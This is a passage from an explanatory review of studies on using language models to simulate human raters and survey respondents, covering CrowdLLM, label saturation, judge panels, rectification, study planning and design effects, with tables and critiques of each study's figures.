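|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 1.27 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Gemma, basic prompt | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Gemma, persona prompting | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Autoencoder without Gemma | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| CrowdLLM | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Combining the two components worked better than either one alone. The improvement was large for offensiveness but small for the mean difficulty of questions, where taking the majority of several Gemma answers already gave an error of 0.68. On the Amazon data, CrowdLLM's errors were 0.21 for beauty products and 0.22 for instruments, compared with 0.87 and 0.46 for the best prompts. Both CrowdLLM and persona prompting used the text of customers' reviews, which usually makes the star rating obvious.

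In the Zurich vote, CrowdLLM missed each project's vote count by an average of 4 votes. Random choices missed by 5, and the prompted models, which were not fitted, missed by 10 to 12. The prompted models did worse than chance because their simulated voters all picked the same projects. The basic prompt's error of 11.92 is what would result if all 36 simulated voters picked the same five projects and those five were about as popular with real voters as the rest. CrowdLLM avoided this, but its error is still large compared with the average of 7.5 votes per project that 36 real voters cast with five votes each.

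These comparisons lack two simple baselines. The first is the average of other people's ratings of the same item. In the crowdsourcing datasets, Lin and colleagues held out raters but not items, so other people had already rated most of the test items. Each offensive text had about seven of these ratings, and their average might have predicted the held-out ratings quite well. The second is a post-hoc map that uses human ratings to correct the level of the ratings from the prompted versions of Gemma. Without this baseline, it isn't clear how much of CrowdLLM's advantage a simple shift up or down would have provided.

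The distribution distances are also hard to interpret. If the human distribution for each item includes only held-out raters, as the description implies, it averages fewer than two ratings for offensiveness and about one for difficulty. Comparing simulators with single ratings favors those that show too little disagreement. Suppose people's ratings of an item are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A perfect simulator would have an average distance of 1.6 from a single human rating, while one in which every simulated person chose 3 would have a distance of 1.2.

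### One percent of the raters

Lin and colleagues report that training on 1% of the raters gave results comparable to training on all of them. They drew this share by rater, not by rating. The offensiveness dataset has about 210 training raters, so 1% is roughly two people. At about 50 ratings each, they would have supplied the "around 100 responses" that the paper mentions. (The 20% that also appears in the paper is the share of raters held out for testing.)

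In a talk also titled *CrowdLLM*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues claim that with 1% of the human data, the method is far better than other methods based on language models. This claim is weaker because the prompted models learned from no human ratings, so beating them requires only that a few ratings are better than none.

The paper's appendix tests the amounts of data separately, and its results don't fit well with the claim that two people are enough:

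| What the researchers increased | Where CrowdLLM's errors flattened |
|---|---|
| Items | 20 to 100 |
| Raters per item | 2 to 4 |
| Raters overall | 50 to 100 |
| Total ratings | Roughly 2,000 to 5,000, often sooner |

The appendix is the better guide because its curves cover three error measures on both datasets. The figures for raters and total ratings roughly agree, since 50 offensiveness raters supply about 2,500 ratings. The curves therefore can't separate the benefit of more raters from the benefit of more ratings.

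Two raters might still produce much of the early improvement. If Gemma's ratings are generally too high, we can see that from a few human ratings. In another test, Lin and colleagues trained the deviation network on only nine ratings, and it still did better than no network when they allowed errors of 0.3 or 0.4 points. Nine ratings are enough to roughly estimate a single shift, which a post-hoc map could also correct. But a network can't learn from two people how ratings vary with age, education and occupation.

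The amount of data needed also depends on how much people differ. Lin and colleagues tested this by treating a trained copy of CrowdLLM as the human population and varying its diversity. With moderate diversity, about ten raters who each rated five to ten items were enough for good results. With high diversity, the error began to stabilize only at about 800 ratings. Real people would probably require more data, because this artificial population came from the same kind of model being fitted to it.

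#### What the theory assumes

Lin and colleagues use an identity to argue that diversity makes a crowd more accurate. The squared error of a crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose the true average is 3 and two simulated raters answer 2 and 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, and the variance of their answers is 2.25. The difference, 0.25, is the squared error of their average answer, 3.5.

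The paper concludes that more diversity reduces the error if everything else stays the same, which it rarely does. Diversity helps only when it brings the simulated people closer to the real ones. For example, if the two raters answer 1 and 6 instead (on a ten-point scale), their spread rises to 6.25, but their average squared error rises to 6.5, so the crowd is no more accurate.

A second theorem shows that CrowdLLM beats the frozen model when the average deviation is close to the gap between the model's answer and the human average. This condition doesn't specify how many ratings the network needs to get that close.

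The theory also provides a confidence interval for an item's true average rating. It extends on each side of the simulated average by

ε₀ + z√((η + s_δ²)/N + s_r²/n).

Here N is the number of simulated people, n is the number of real ratings of that item, ε₀ is the error on the training ratings, and η is the randomness of the frozen model. The variance of the deviations is s_δ², and the variance of the differences between simulated and real ratings is s_r². For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.

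Simulating more people shrinks only the term with N. If s_r is 1, the term with n adds about 1.4 points on each side when an item has two real ratings and 0.2 when it has 100, however many people the developer simulates. The proof also assumes that n and N both grow without limit, whereas the offensive texts had about nine ratings each, so the theory can't justify training on two people.

### Three raters or a hundred per item

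CrowdLLM's errors leveled off at two to four raters per item, but the number of raters needed depends on what the researcher measures. Kohli (2026) showed this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 raters each gave every sentence pair one of three labels. Kohli used 2,179 sentence pairs for training, 467 to decide when to stop training and 467 for testing.

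For each training pair, Kohli randomly drew between 3 and 100 of the raters and calculated their label distribution. He then fine-tuned the small model DeBERTa to predict these distributions, with 25 runs at each sample size. A separate model learned only the majority labels. He used two measures:

- KL divergence measures how far the predicted distribution is from the human one. It is the excess loss from the discussion of fine-tuning, and equals 0 when the distributions match.
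- Entropy correlation measures whether the model is uncertain about the same items that people disagree about. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and highest when people are evenly split.

The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to all 100 raters each sample size achieved.

| Raters per item | Training ratings | KL divergence | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
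|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 6,537 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 10,895 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 21,790 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 43,580 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 108,950 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 217,900 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Ten raters per item gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, while entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. One reason is that three raters can only all agree, split two to one, or all disagree. If 62% of people choose one label, 25% another and 13% the third, three random raters would be unanimous about 26% of the time, making a contested item look uncontested. Ten raters would be unanimous less than 1% of the time.

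Training on many items partly offsets this noise. The entropy of three raters' labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 raters' labels, while a model trained on three ratings per item reached 0.57 on items outside its training data. So to find contested items, a developer might do better to train a model on thousands of items with three ratings each than to ask three people about each new item. Asking ten people about each new item would work better still, with a correlation of 0.74.

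Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs no additional ratings. It replaces every majority label with the same mixture, such as 80% for the majority label and 20% divided evenly among all three labels. This achieved over half of the improvement in KL divergence but none of the improvement in entropy correlation. Like AlpacaFarm's random flips, label smoothing adds the same amount of uncertainty to every item.

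A developer with few raters can also add a small fraction to each label's count before calculating the shares. With three labels and a fraction of one-third, the shares from three unanimous raters become 83%, 8% and 8% instead of 100%, 0% and 0%. With ten raters per item, this adjustment closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence between majority labels and all 100 raters, and 87% of the gap in entropy correlation.

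The results for the smallest sample sizes look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Kohli always used all 100 raters for the 467 items that determined when training stopped. Those items had 46,700 ratings, seven times as many as the training set with three raters per item. A developer with only three ratings per item would have much noisier data for deciding when to stop.

The thresholds may also differ on other tasks. Kohli repeated the test on 990 chatbot conversations, each labeled safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Three raters per item gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Both measures improved faster than in the original test, but the gap between them was similar.

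Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether it is better to collect three ratings on each of 2,179 items (6,537 in total) or ten on each of about 650. Bisharat and colleagues' map worked as well with one rating per comment as with five, which suggests collecting more items before collecting more ratings per item.

### More judges for the same labels

A developer can also get more from the same labels by adding model judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) studied panels of language models and reward models that pick the better of two answers. The labels were the correct choices from four benchmarks rather than raters' opinions, so the result is about estimating the chance that an answer is correct, not about simulating disagreement.

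Li's method uses some labeled pairs to learn how reliable each judge is. A judge that was right on c of n pairs gets the weight

ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)).

A judge that was right on 14 of 20 pairs gets a weight of 0.76. One that was right on 6 of 20 gets −0.76, so its vote counts for the other answer. The program adds up the weighted votes, converts the total into a probability, and adjusts that probability with a three-parameter post-hoc map.

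On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, Li's panel of 104 judges reached an average loss of 0.01 with 75 labels. The common alternative is to keep only the most accurate judges, but the best five needed more than 300 labels to reach the same loss.

These losses are suspiciously low. Whenever the method gives the correct answer a probability below 50%, the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. An average of 0.01 therefore means the method was wrong on no more than 1.4% of pairs. Before calibration, the full panel was wrong on 6.4%. The gap is even larger on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, where the panel was wrong on 26% of pairs before calibration and at most 2.3% after.

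Adjusting one probability with three parameters normally can't produce such an improvement. It could if the data always listed the correct answer first, because the map could then learn to choose the first answer regardless of the judges' outputs. Li randomized the order in which some of the judges received the answers, but the labels could still have this problem. If this is the explanation, 75 labels were enough for the map to learn to always choose the first answer, and the comparison is no evidence about how many labels a panel needs.

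The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges is stronger. Adding a judge can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because an ideal method could ignore it, and even a judge that is usually wrong can be informative. But a real method has to estimate each judge's reliability, and those estimates are noisy when there are few labels. LLM-RUBRIC is better evidence that additional model outputs can help, because eight extra questions greatly improved its predictions of real people's ratings.

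### Simulated and human preferences for training

When developers use simulated raters to train a chatbot, the quality of the finished chatbot matters more than how closely the simulated ratings match human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated preferences at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on an earlier project's payments to crowd workers. A simulated comparison cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 simulated ones.

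One language model wrote the simulated conversations and two candidate answers. Another model compared the answers 32 times, and the researchers kept the majority verdict. They then trained three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human or simulated preferences. A third language model compared the trained models' answers with reference answers to 2,048 test requests.

Most of the improvement from simulated data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and then results leveled off or got worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that data quality limited the improvement, since one small model wrote every conversation and one judge labeled them all. Human data barely helped at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons, the best human helpfulness data beat the best simulated result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data didn't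 catch up with simulated data at any budget.

The crossover on helpfulness could fall anywhere between 769 and 10,000 human comparisons, because the researchers tested no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000. The language model that scored the results may favor chatbots trained on another language model's preferences. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the paper's authors 72% and 76% of the time. That is close to the 80% at which they agreed with each other, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest bias.

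Training on a small amount of human data can be worse than training on none. For Qwen-2.5-7B on summarization, the share of answers that beat the reference was 41% before training and fell to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It returned to 42% with 6,000 comparisons and reached 53% with 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues think that a small dataset may damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. In this case, a developer who stopped after a few hundred comparisons would have wrongly concluded that human data doesn't help.

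The researchers tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on simulated data. No mixture's average result beat that of the better source alone. Simulated comparisons are so cheap that they outnumbered human ones by almost seven to one in the helpfulness mixture, even with 95% of the budget spent on human data.

Choosing which comparisons people label may work better than mixing in human labels at random. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that sends people the comparisons a language model has probably labeled wrongly, and reports matching full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. A random 6% probably wouldn't do as well, since most of those labels would only confirm what the model already got right.

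### Where the curves flatten

The next table compares these results with earlier ones. It omits Choi and colleagues' study of the Korean survey because they used only one pilot size. Most of the studies tested new items, but few tested new people. Kohli found in a separate check that training on label distributions still beat label smoothing when 20 held-out raters supplied the test labels, but he didn't repeat the curve with those raters.

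| Study | Humans | Target | Where the curve flattened | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 263 and 458 crowd workers rating texts and questions | Mean ratings and label distributions | 50 to 100 raters, 2 to 4 per item | 20% of raters in the main test |
| Kohli | 100 raters for each of 3,113 sentence pairs | Label distributions | About 10 raters per item | 467 items |
| Kohli | The same raters | Which items people disagree about | 20 to 50 raters per item | 467 items |
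| Hashemi and colleagues | 24 annotators rating chatbot conversations | Each rater's satisfaction | About 593 questionnaires | 223 conversations, rated by 13 of the same people |
| Kolluri and colleagues | 400,491 participants in 210 experiments | Answer distributions | About 32,000 people | 40 experiments |
| Subasic and colleagues | Raters of summaries, chatbot answers and conversations | Ratings of single items | No clear point; 200 ratings came within 5% to 6% of the lowest error | 30% of the data |
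| Li | None; benchmark answers served as labels | Chance that an answer is correct | Reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels | Separate answer pairs |
| Banerjee and colleagues, simulated data | None in training | Chatbot quality | A few hundred dollars, or tens of thousands of comparisons | 2,048 requests per task |
| Banerjee and colleagues, human data | People who compared chatbot answers | Helpfulness | Had not flattened at 10,000 comparisons | 2,048 requests |

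## How many human ratings can a simulator save?

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human comparison of two chatbot answers costs as much as 130 simulated ones. At that price, a researcher could save money by replacing a survey of 200 people with 20,000 simulated answers, but the result would look more precise without being more accurate.

### Why more simulated answers can mislead

Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement, but 60% of a simulator's answers are "agree". The table shows the 95% confidence interval for different numbers of simulated answers, assuming exactly 60% of each sample is "agree".

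| Simulated answers | 95% interval | Contains the true 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | Yes |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | No |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | No |

The interval accounts only for random variation between simulated answers. Drawing more answers averages out that variation but doesn't reduce the 20-point bias. With very few answers, the interval includes the true value but is too wide to be useful, and it narrows around the wrong value as more are added.

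The best number of answers depends on the simulator's bias, which the researcher doesn't know for a new question. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate it from old questions. (They are a different team from the developers of Distribution Shift Alignment.)

### The number of people a model is worth

Their method has six steps:

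1. Take a set of past questions that many real people have answered.
2. Have the model simulate a large number of answers to each question, using randomly drawn descriptions of people.
3. For every number k, compute an interval for each question from its first k simulated answers.
4. Count how often the real human average lies outside the interval.
5. Choose the largest k for which the misses stay within a set limit, both at k and at every smaller number.
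6. For a new question, simulate k answers and report the resulting interval.

The interval in the third step is

simulated average ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and C is a number greater than 1 that widens the interval. The widening is necessary because an ordinary 95% interval around a biased average contains the true value less than 95% of the time at any k.

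For 95% intervals, the limit in the fifth step is 2.5% of questions, not 5%, because the researcher might see only half of the true misses. The human average is only an estimate of the value for the whole population, and it is about equally likely to be too high or too low. When an interval misses the population value, the human average is on the far side of that value from the interval at least roughly half the time, so the researcher counts a miss in those cases.

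Huang and colleagues interpret the result by comparing a language model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. In this analogy, the model contains a fixed group of real people, and each query returns the answer of one of them at random. A million queries would measure the group's opinions precisely but reveal no more about the population than the group itself does. The group's estimated size is k/C, so a model with k = 100 and C = 2 is as informative as 50 people.

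For yes-or-no questions, the size is approximately

1.96² × q(1 − q)/(p − q)²,

where p is the human share of "yes" answers and q is the simulated share. With 40% and 60%, this gives 23 people. Halving the gap to 10 points would raise it to 92. The relevant gap is one that the model exceeds on only about 5% of questions, so a few bad failures can outweigh good performance on typical questions.

#### Results for eight models

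Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, on two datasets. The first was OpinionQA, the collection of US survey questions from the value-profile study. They used 385 questions with at least 400 human answers each, from more than 32,000 people, and converted the five answer options to scores between −1 and 1. The second dataset contained 412 multiple-choice mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform, each answered by at least 100 students. The goal there was to estimate the share of students who would answer each question correctly.

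They set C to 2, chose k using 60% of the questions, and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. The intervals missed the human values about as often as intended, or less. GPT-4o was worth the most on the opinion questions, at about 58 people. On the mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. One likely reason is that a model that can answer correctly has trouble reproducing a 12-year-old's mistakes.

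These numbers make the models look more useful than they are. The researchers' experiments used a more cautious interval than the one above. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, this interval is ±0.59 for GPT-4o's 116 answers (58 × 2), on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual formula gives ±0.15 for 58 real people, and with about four people it would give ±0.59. So GPT-4o matches 58 people only if their answers go through the same cautious formula. For a model worth 20 people on the mathematics questions, the interval extends at least 52 percentage points in each direction, which rules out almost nothing. The estimates are better suited to comparing models than to deciding how many people to leave out of a survey.

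#### New questions must resemble the old ones

The method assumes that the new question and the past ones are independent random draws from the same pool. A researcher who chooses k using long-standing questions about religion and health can't rely on that k for a question about last month's election. Even within the pool, the guarantee holds only on average across questions, so the intervals could be wrong for a whole topic.

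The guarantee also depends on the number of past questions. With 231 of them (60% of 385), intervals aimed at 95% coverage are guaranteed to contain the true value at least 86% of the time, though they did better in the tests. Those 231 questions had more than 92,000 human answers. The method therefore saves human data only for someone who already has a large archive of human answers, or who will ask many similar questions later.

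### Worth alone and worth as a supplement

The number of people a model is worth measures how well the model performs without any human answers to the new question. For the same simulator, this number can differ widely from the effective sample size gained by rectification, which measures how much the model adds to answers the researcher has already collected.

A simulator that rates every tweet 20 points too high but otherwise predicts people's ratings well is worth only a couple of dozen people when used alone, because its average is wrong. It is very useful as a supplement to human ratings, because rectification removes the constant error. A simulator that gets the average right on every question but assigns the individual answers at random would be worth thousands of people when used alone. It would add nothing to a human sample, because its answers don't correlate with people's answers.

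A researcher with 100 human answers therefore can't add GPT-4o's 58 and claim a sample of 158. The number of answers she gains depends on the correlation between simulated and human answers, and it grows with the human sample. The 13% gain calculated earlier for a correlation of 0.35 adds 13 answers to a sample of 100 but 130 to a sample of 1,000, if the ratio of simulated to human answers stays the same.

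### A limit of one half

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge that is also 90% accurate marks each answer as right or wrong. The judge makes ten mistakes. In the best case, it marks all ten wrong answers as wrong, along with ten correct ones. An answer marked wrong is then just as likely to be right as wrong, so a person still has to check it. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so the judge can save at most 44% of the human labels. If the model and judge remain equally accurate, this limit approaches 50% as their accuracy approaches 100%.

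A judge that made only three mistakes could save up to 74% of the human ratings. Developers who evaluate the strongest available model usually don't have such a judge, because it would have to be more accurate than that model.

The condition doesn't apply to most simulations of raters. A rating of how offensive a tweet is, for example, has no correct answer, and no model is being evaluated whose accuracy could be compared with the simulator's. Some of the savings reported earlier exceed one half, including the best results of Gligorić and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues.

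Disagreement between raters also limits the savings. In Leonardelli and colleagues' collection of tweets, two people who rate the same tweet disagree about 28% of the time. If half of all ratings are "offensive", ratings of two randomly chosen tweets disagree 50% of the time. Knowing each tweet's exact label distribution would therefore remove at most 43% of the variance in single ratings (1 − 0.284/0.5). A researcher who collects one rating per tweet could save at most 43% of her ratings, even with a simulator that predicted those distributions perfectly. The limit would be higher for a collection on which raters disagreed less.

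### Why recent measurements disagree

Two papers from 2026 give quite different impressions of how much a judge can add. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that compares AI systems using many judge scores and a few human labels. The package corrects the scores with prediction-powered inference and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb derived from simulations, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

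By the variance formula, the effective number of labels at the 0.4 threshold is at most 1.67 times the actual number, and about 1.5 times with five additional simulated ratings for each human one. At the 0.2 threshold, it is at most 1.25 times. A gain that small can easily disappear when the researcher has to estimate the simulator's weight from a few dozen labels.

Lyu and Thompson found no consistent gain. They used ratings from US workers with experience in the relevant occupation, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks, such as summarizing a legal case, on a nine-point scale on which 7 meant usable without edits. The test data contained 4,501 responses to 515 tasks, with each response rated once by one of 901 workers. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 33 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt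 and training.

Most of the judges partly predicted which responses workers preferred, but they used the scale very differently. Workers found 61% of the responses acceptable, while the share rated acceptable by each judge ranged from 3% to 98%. Calibration removed nearly all of the error in the average rating, but the calibrated scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings.

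To test rectification, Lyu and Thompson pretended to have human ratings for only 5% to 50% of the tasks, and repeated each setting 500 times. They fitted an isotonic map to those ratings with cross-fitting, then corrected the estimates. The typical corrected estimate was exactly as precise as one from the human ratings alone, but its confidence interval was 2% to 12% wider. Giving the raw simulator scores a tuned weight instead changed the standard error by −4% to +2%. Giving them full weight raised it by up to 80%. With an 80% increase, 100 human ratings give only about the precision that 31 would give alone.

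#### Correlation

The weak correlation explains most of the difference between the two papers. The judges' squared correlation of 0.085 is far below Arawjo's minimum of 0.2, so a researcher following that rule of thumb would have rejected them. At that correlation, the variance formula gives a gain of at most 9% in effective sample size. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a typical saving for other tasks.

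The correlation may be low partly because single human ratings vary so much. Each response had only one rating, so Lyu and Thompson couldn't tell how much of the remaining variance came from disagreement between workers and how much from errors by the judges. A simple model based on word counts, trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings, ranked responses almost as well as the best judge and was no worse for rectification.

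#### Clustering

The human ratings are also clustered by task. The researchers selected whole tasks for rating, with an average of nearly nine ratings per task, so the smallest budget of about 225 ratings covered only 26 tasks. Ratings of the same task tend to resemble each other, so these contain less information than single ratings of 225 unrelated tasks would, both for estimating the average and for fitting the correction.

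Sampling by task also makes a judge's correlation with the average rating of each task more important than its correlation with individual ratings. Much of the sampling error comes from whether the selected tasks happen to be ones that AI does well. To correct for that, a judge's scores have to reflect which tasks have better responses overall, and ranking the responses to one task doesn't help. One fine-tuned judge was the best at ranking when it saw all the responses to a task together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with workers' ratings of single responses but only 0.10 with their averages for each task. When the same model rated responses one at a time, both correlations were about 0.21. As expected, this second method gave slightly narrower intervals for the average rating, although they were still wider than the human-only intervals.

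Correction probably widened the intervals partly because Lyu and Thompson added a margin to them for uncertainty in the fitted map. They describe the margin's size as a heuristic. The corrected estimates were typically no less precise than the human-only ones, and clustering alone can't explain the extra width because the human-only intervals also allow for it.

#### High agreement can be dangerous

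Researchers still need the correction when a judge agrees very closely with people. For many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, Arawjo found that the risk of a false positive from uncorrected judge scores was highest when agreement was almost perfect. As in the example of 10,000 simulated answers, the likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias toward one of the systems being compared can look statistically significant. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real judge in "substantial agreement" with people would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

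### Planning a study in two stages

A researcher can estimate how many human ratings a simulator will save before she collects most of her data. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the problem as a two-stage sample. A model first rates all N items. People then rate a random n of them, and the researcher uses their ratings to correct the model's average.

To plan the study, she first does a standard calculation of how many human ratings she would need without a model. Call this number n*. She then estimates R², the squared correlation between the model's ratings and human ones, from a pilot or earlier data. Rearranging Kim's variance equation gives the number of human ratings that provides the same precision:

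n = N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²).

Suppose she needs 200 human ratings without a model, and the model can rate 2,000 items:

| R² | Human ratings needed, 2,000 items | Human ratings needed, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.085 | 185 | 183 |
| 0.2 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |

The last column is n*(1 − R²), the minimum number of human ratings she needs no matter how many ratings she simulates. With 2,000 items, she is already close to this minimum. If R² is 0.7 and only 400 items are available, she needs 93 human ratings instead of 65. With 200 items, she saves nothing, because the simulator contributes only through items that people haven't rated.

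Kim argues that even a model with a modest R² reduces the number of human ratings needed. That is true in the formula, but saving 15 ratings out of 200 may not justify the work of setting up the model and the correction. Arawjo's thresholds are more realistic for small studies.

The plan's weak point is the estimate of R². If 50 pilot ratings give a value of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.60, and the number of human ratings needed could be from 86 to 167. An estimate that is too high makes the study too small. If she plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, her 65 ratings will give the precision of about 106 ratings without the simulator, instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values. The pilot ratings can count toward the final sample if she chose the items at random and doesn't change the model afterward.

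The formula also assumes independent ratings, such as 65 ratings from 65 people who each rate a different item.

If the model predicts some kinds of items better than others, researchers can collect more human ratings of the difficult ones. Kim gives an example with two kinds of items, 500 of each, where R² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. To match 200 human ratings, the smallest plan uses 94, with 33 for the predictable items and 61 for the others. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. A plan that wrongly concentrates on the predictable items, with 150 ratings for them and 45 for the others, needs 195. Avoiding a bad allocation therefore matters more than finding the best one. Across the cases Kim examined, using separate rates required at most 12.9% fewer ratings than using a single rate.

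### When calibration costs more than it saves

In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal that researchers calibrate a model on some human responses, then use simulated responses in place of the main study. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its examples use invented numbers.

The procedure starts with at least 500 pairs, each containing one human and one simulated response to the same prompt. The researcher uses these pairs to estimate the model's bias and how much its responses vary. If the bias is smaller than the effect she is looking for, she calculates how many simulated responses to collect. She then checks that the simulated estimate of the effect agrees with the estimate from a human sample as large as the one in the original study.

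The next table counts the human responses in Yang's four worked examples.

| Example | Human-only study | Calibration | Calibration plus final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of immigration | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Two product descriptions | 170 | 500 | 670 |
| Four teaching methods | 700 | 500 (the minimum; the example gives no number) | 1,200 |
| Larger framing survey | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |

In the first two examples, calibration alone takes more than twice as many people as the study it is supposed to replace. Once the final check is included, every example needs more human data than a study without a model. The last two examples save human data only under another version of the procedure, which lets the researcher use part of the calibration data for the check.

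The paper's main saving, 75%, comes from the larger framing survey. At $8 per person, 2,000 people cost $16,000, while 500 people and 3,246 simulated responses cost $4,006. The $4,006 leaves out the final human sample and the 100 people who check whether the prompts are clear. Yang also reports savings of 75% and 80% for two studies of software design, but those studies use 150 and 80 human responses for calibration, far below the procedure's minimum of 500.

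Even without those costs, 500 pairs are probably too few for the larger survey, which looks for an effect of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If detecting it with the usual 80% probability takes 1,000 people per group, the responses must have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The bias estimated from 500 pairs is then uncertain by about ±0.05, unless the simulated responses track those of individual people. Under Yang's procedure, researchers should assume the largest bias within this margin, about 0.056. That exceeds the effect, so the study should stop. The example instead uses the point estimate of 0.004.

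The problem would arise with any numbers, because measuring a model's bias takes about as many people as measuring the human average with the same precision. The exception is when the model predicts individual responses well, but then the researcher could use rectification instead.

Yang's formula for the number of simulated responses also makes the mistake of drawing more answers around a biased value. It calls for more responses when the bias is large, on the assumption that the bias hides part of the effect. But bias can also exaggerate an effect or create one where none exists, and more simulated responses then make a false finding more likely.

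Calibrating on 500 people could be worthwhile if the researcher used the result for many later studies. She would then be assuming, as Huang and colleagues do, that the model's errors on new questions resemble its errors on the old ones.

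## What happens when only a few people supplied the ratings?

Kim's planning formula assumes that every human rating comes from a different person, but most datasets contain multiple ratings from the same person. For example, each rater supplied about 50 ratings in the offensiveness data that Lin and colleagues used to test CrowdLLM. Some people are consistently harsh and others are lenient, so a person's second rating adds less information than a first rating from someone new.

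### The design effect

Suppose k people each rate m different items, and let V be the variance of single ratings. A share c of that variance comes from consistent differences between people, such as harshness. The variance of the overall average is then

cV/k + (1 − c)V/(km).

Differences between people average out only over the k people, while everything else averages out over all km ratings. If the ratings were independent, the variance would be V/(km). The actual variance is larger by a factor of

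1 + (m − 1)c,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of ratings by this factor gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally precise. The table does this for 1,000 ratings.

| People | Ratings each | Worth if c = 0.05 | Worth if c = 0.1 | Worth if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 168 | 92 | 33 |
| 50 | 20 | 513 | 345 | 149 |
| 200 | 5 | 833 | 714 | 455 |
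| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Collecting more ratings from the same ten people hardly helps. If the correlation between ratings from the same person is c = 0.1, 10,000 ratings from these ten people are only as informative as about 99 independent ratings. With k people, the equivalent number of independent ratings can never exceed k/c, which is 100 here.

A researcher who ignores the design effect will be too confident. If 45% of 1,000 ratings are "offensive", the usual 95% interval is about ±3 percentage points. With ten raters and c = 0.1, it should be about ±10. To get a realistic interval by resampling, she should draw people with all their ratings, not single ratings.

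A good simulator can't make up for having few raters. Suppose it explains 40% of the variance in ratings because it predicts which items people find offensive, but it has no information about the raters. With 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people, rectification could raise the effective sample size to about 1,667. With 1,000 ratings from ten people, the effective sample size would rise only from 92 to 95, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which ten people took part, and the simulator doesn't reduce that.

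The design effect matters most for the overall level of the ratings. If the same ten people rate two tweets, their general harshness affects both ratings and cancels out of the comparison. A small panel can therefore show fairly well which tweets are more offensive, even when its ratings provide only a very uncertain estimate of the overall level for a post-hoc map.

### The chance of missing a group

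A small sample may also contain nobody from a particular group. If the group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that k randomly chosen raters include none of its members is (1 − p)^k.

| Group's share of the population | 2 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
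| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

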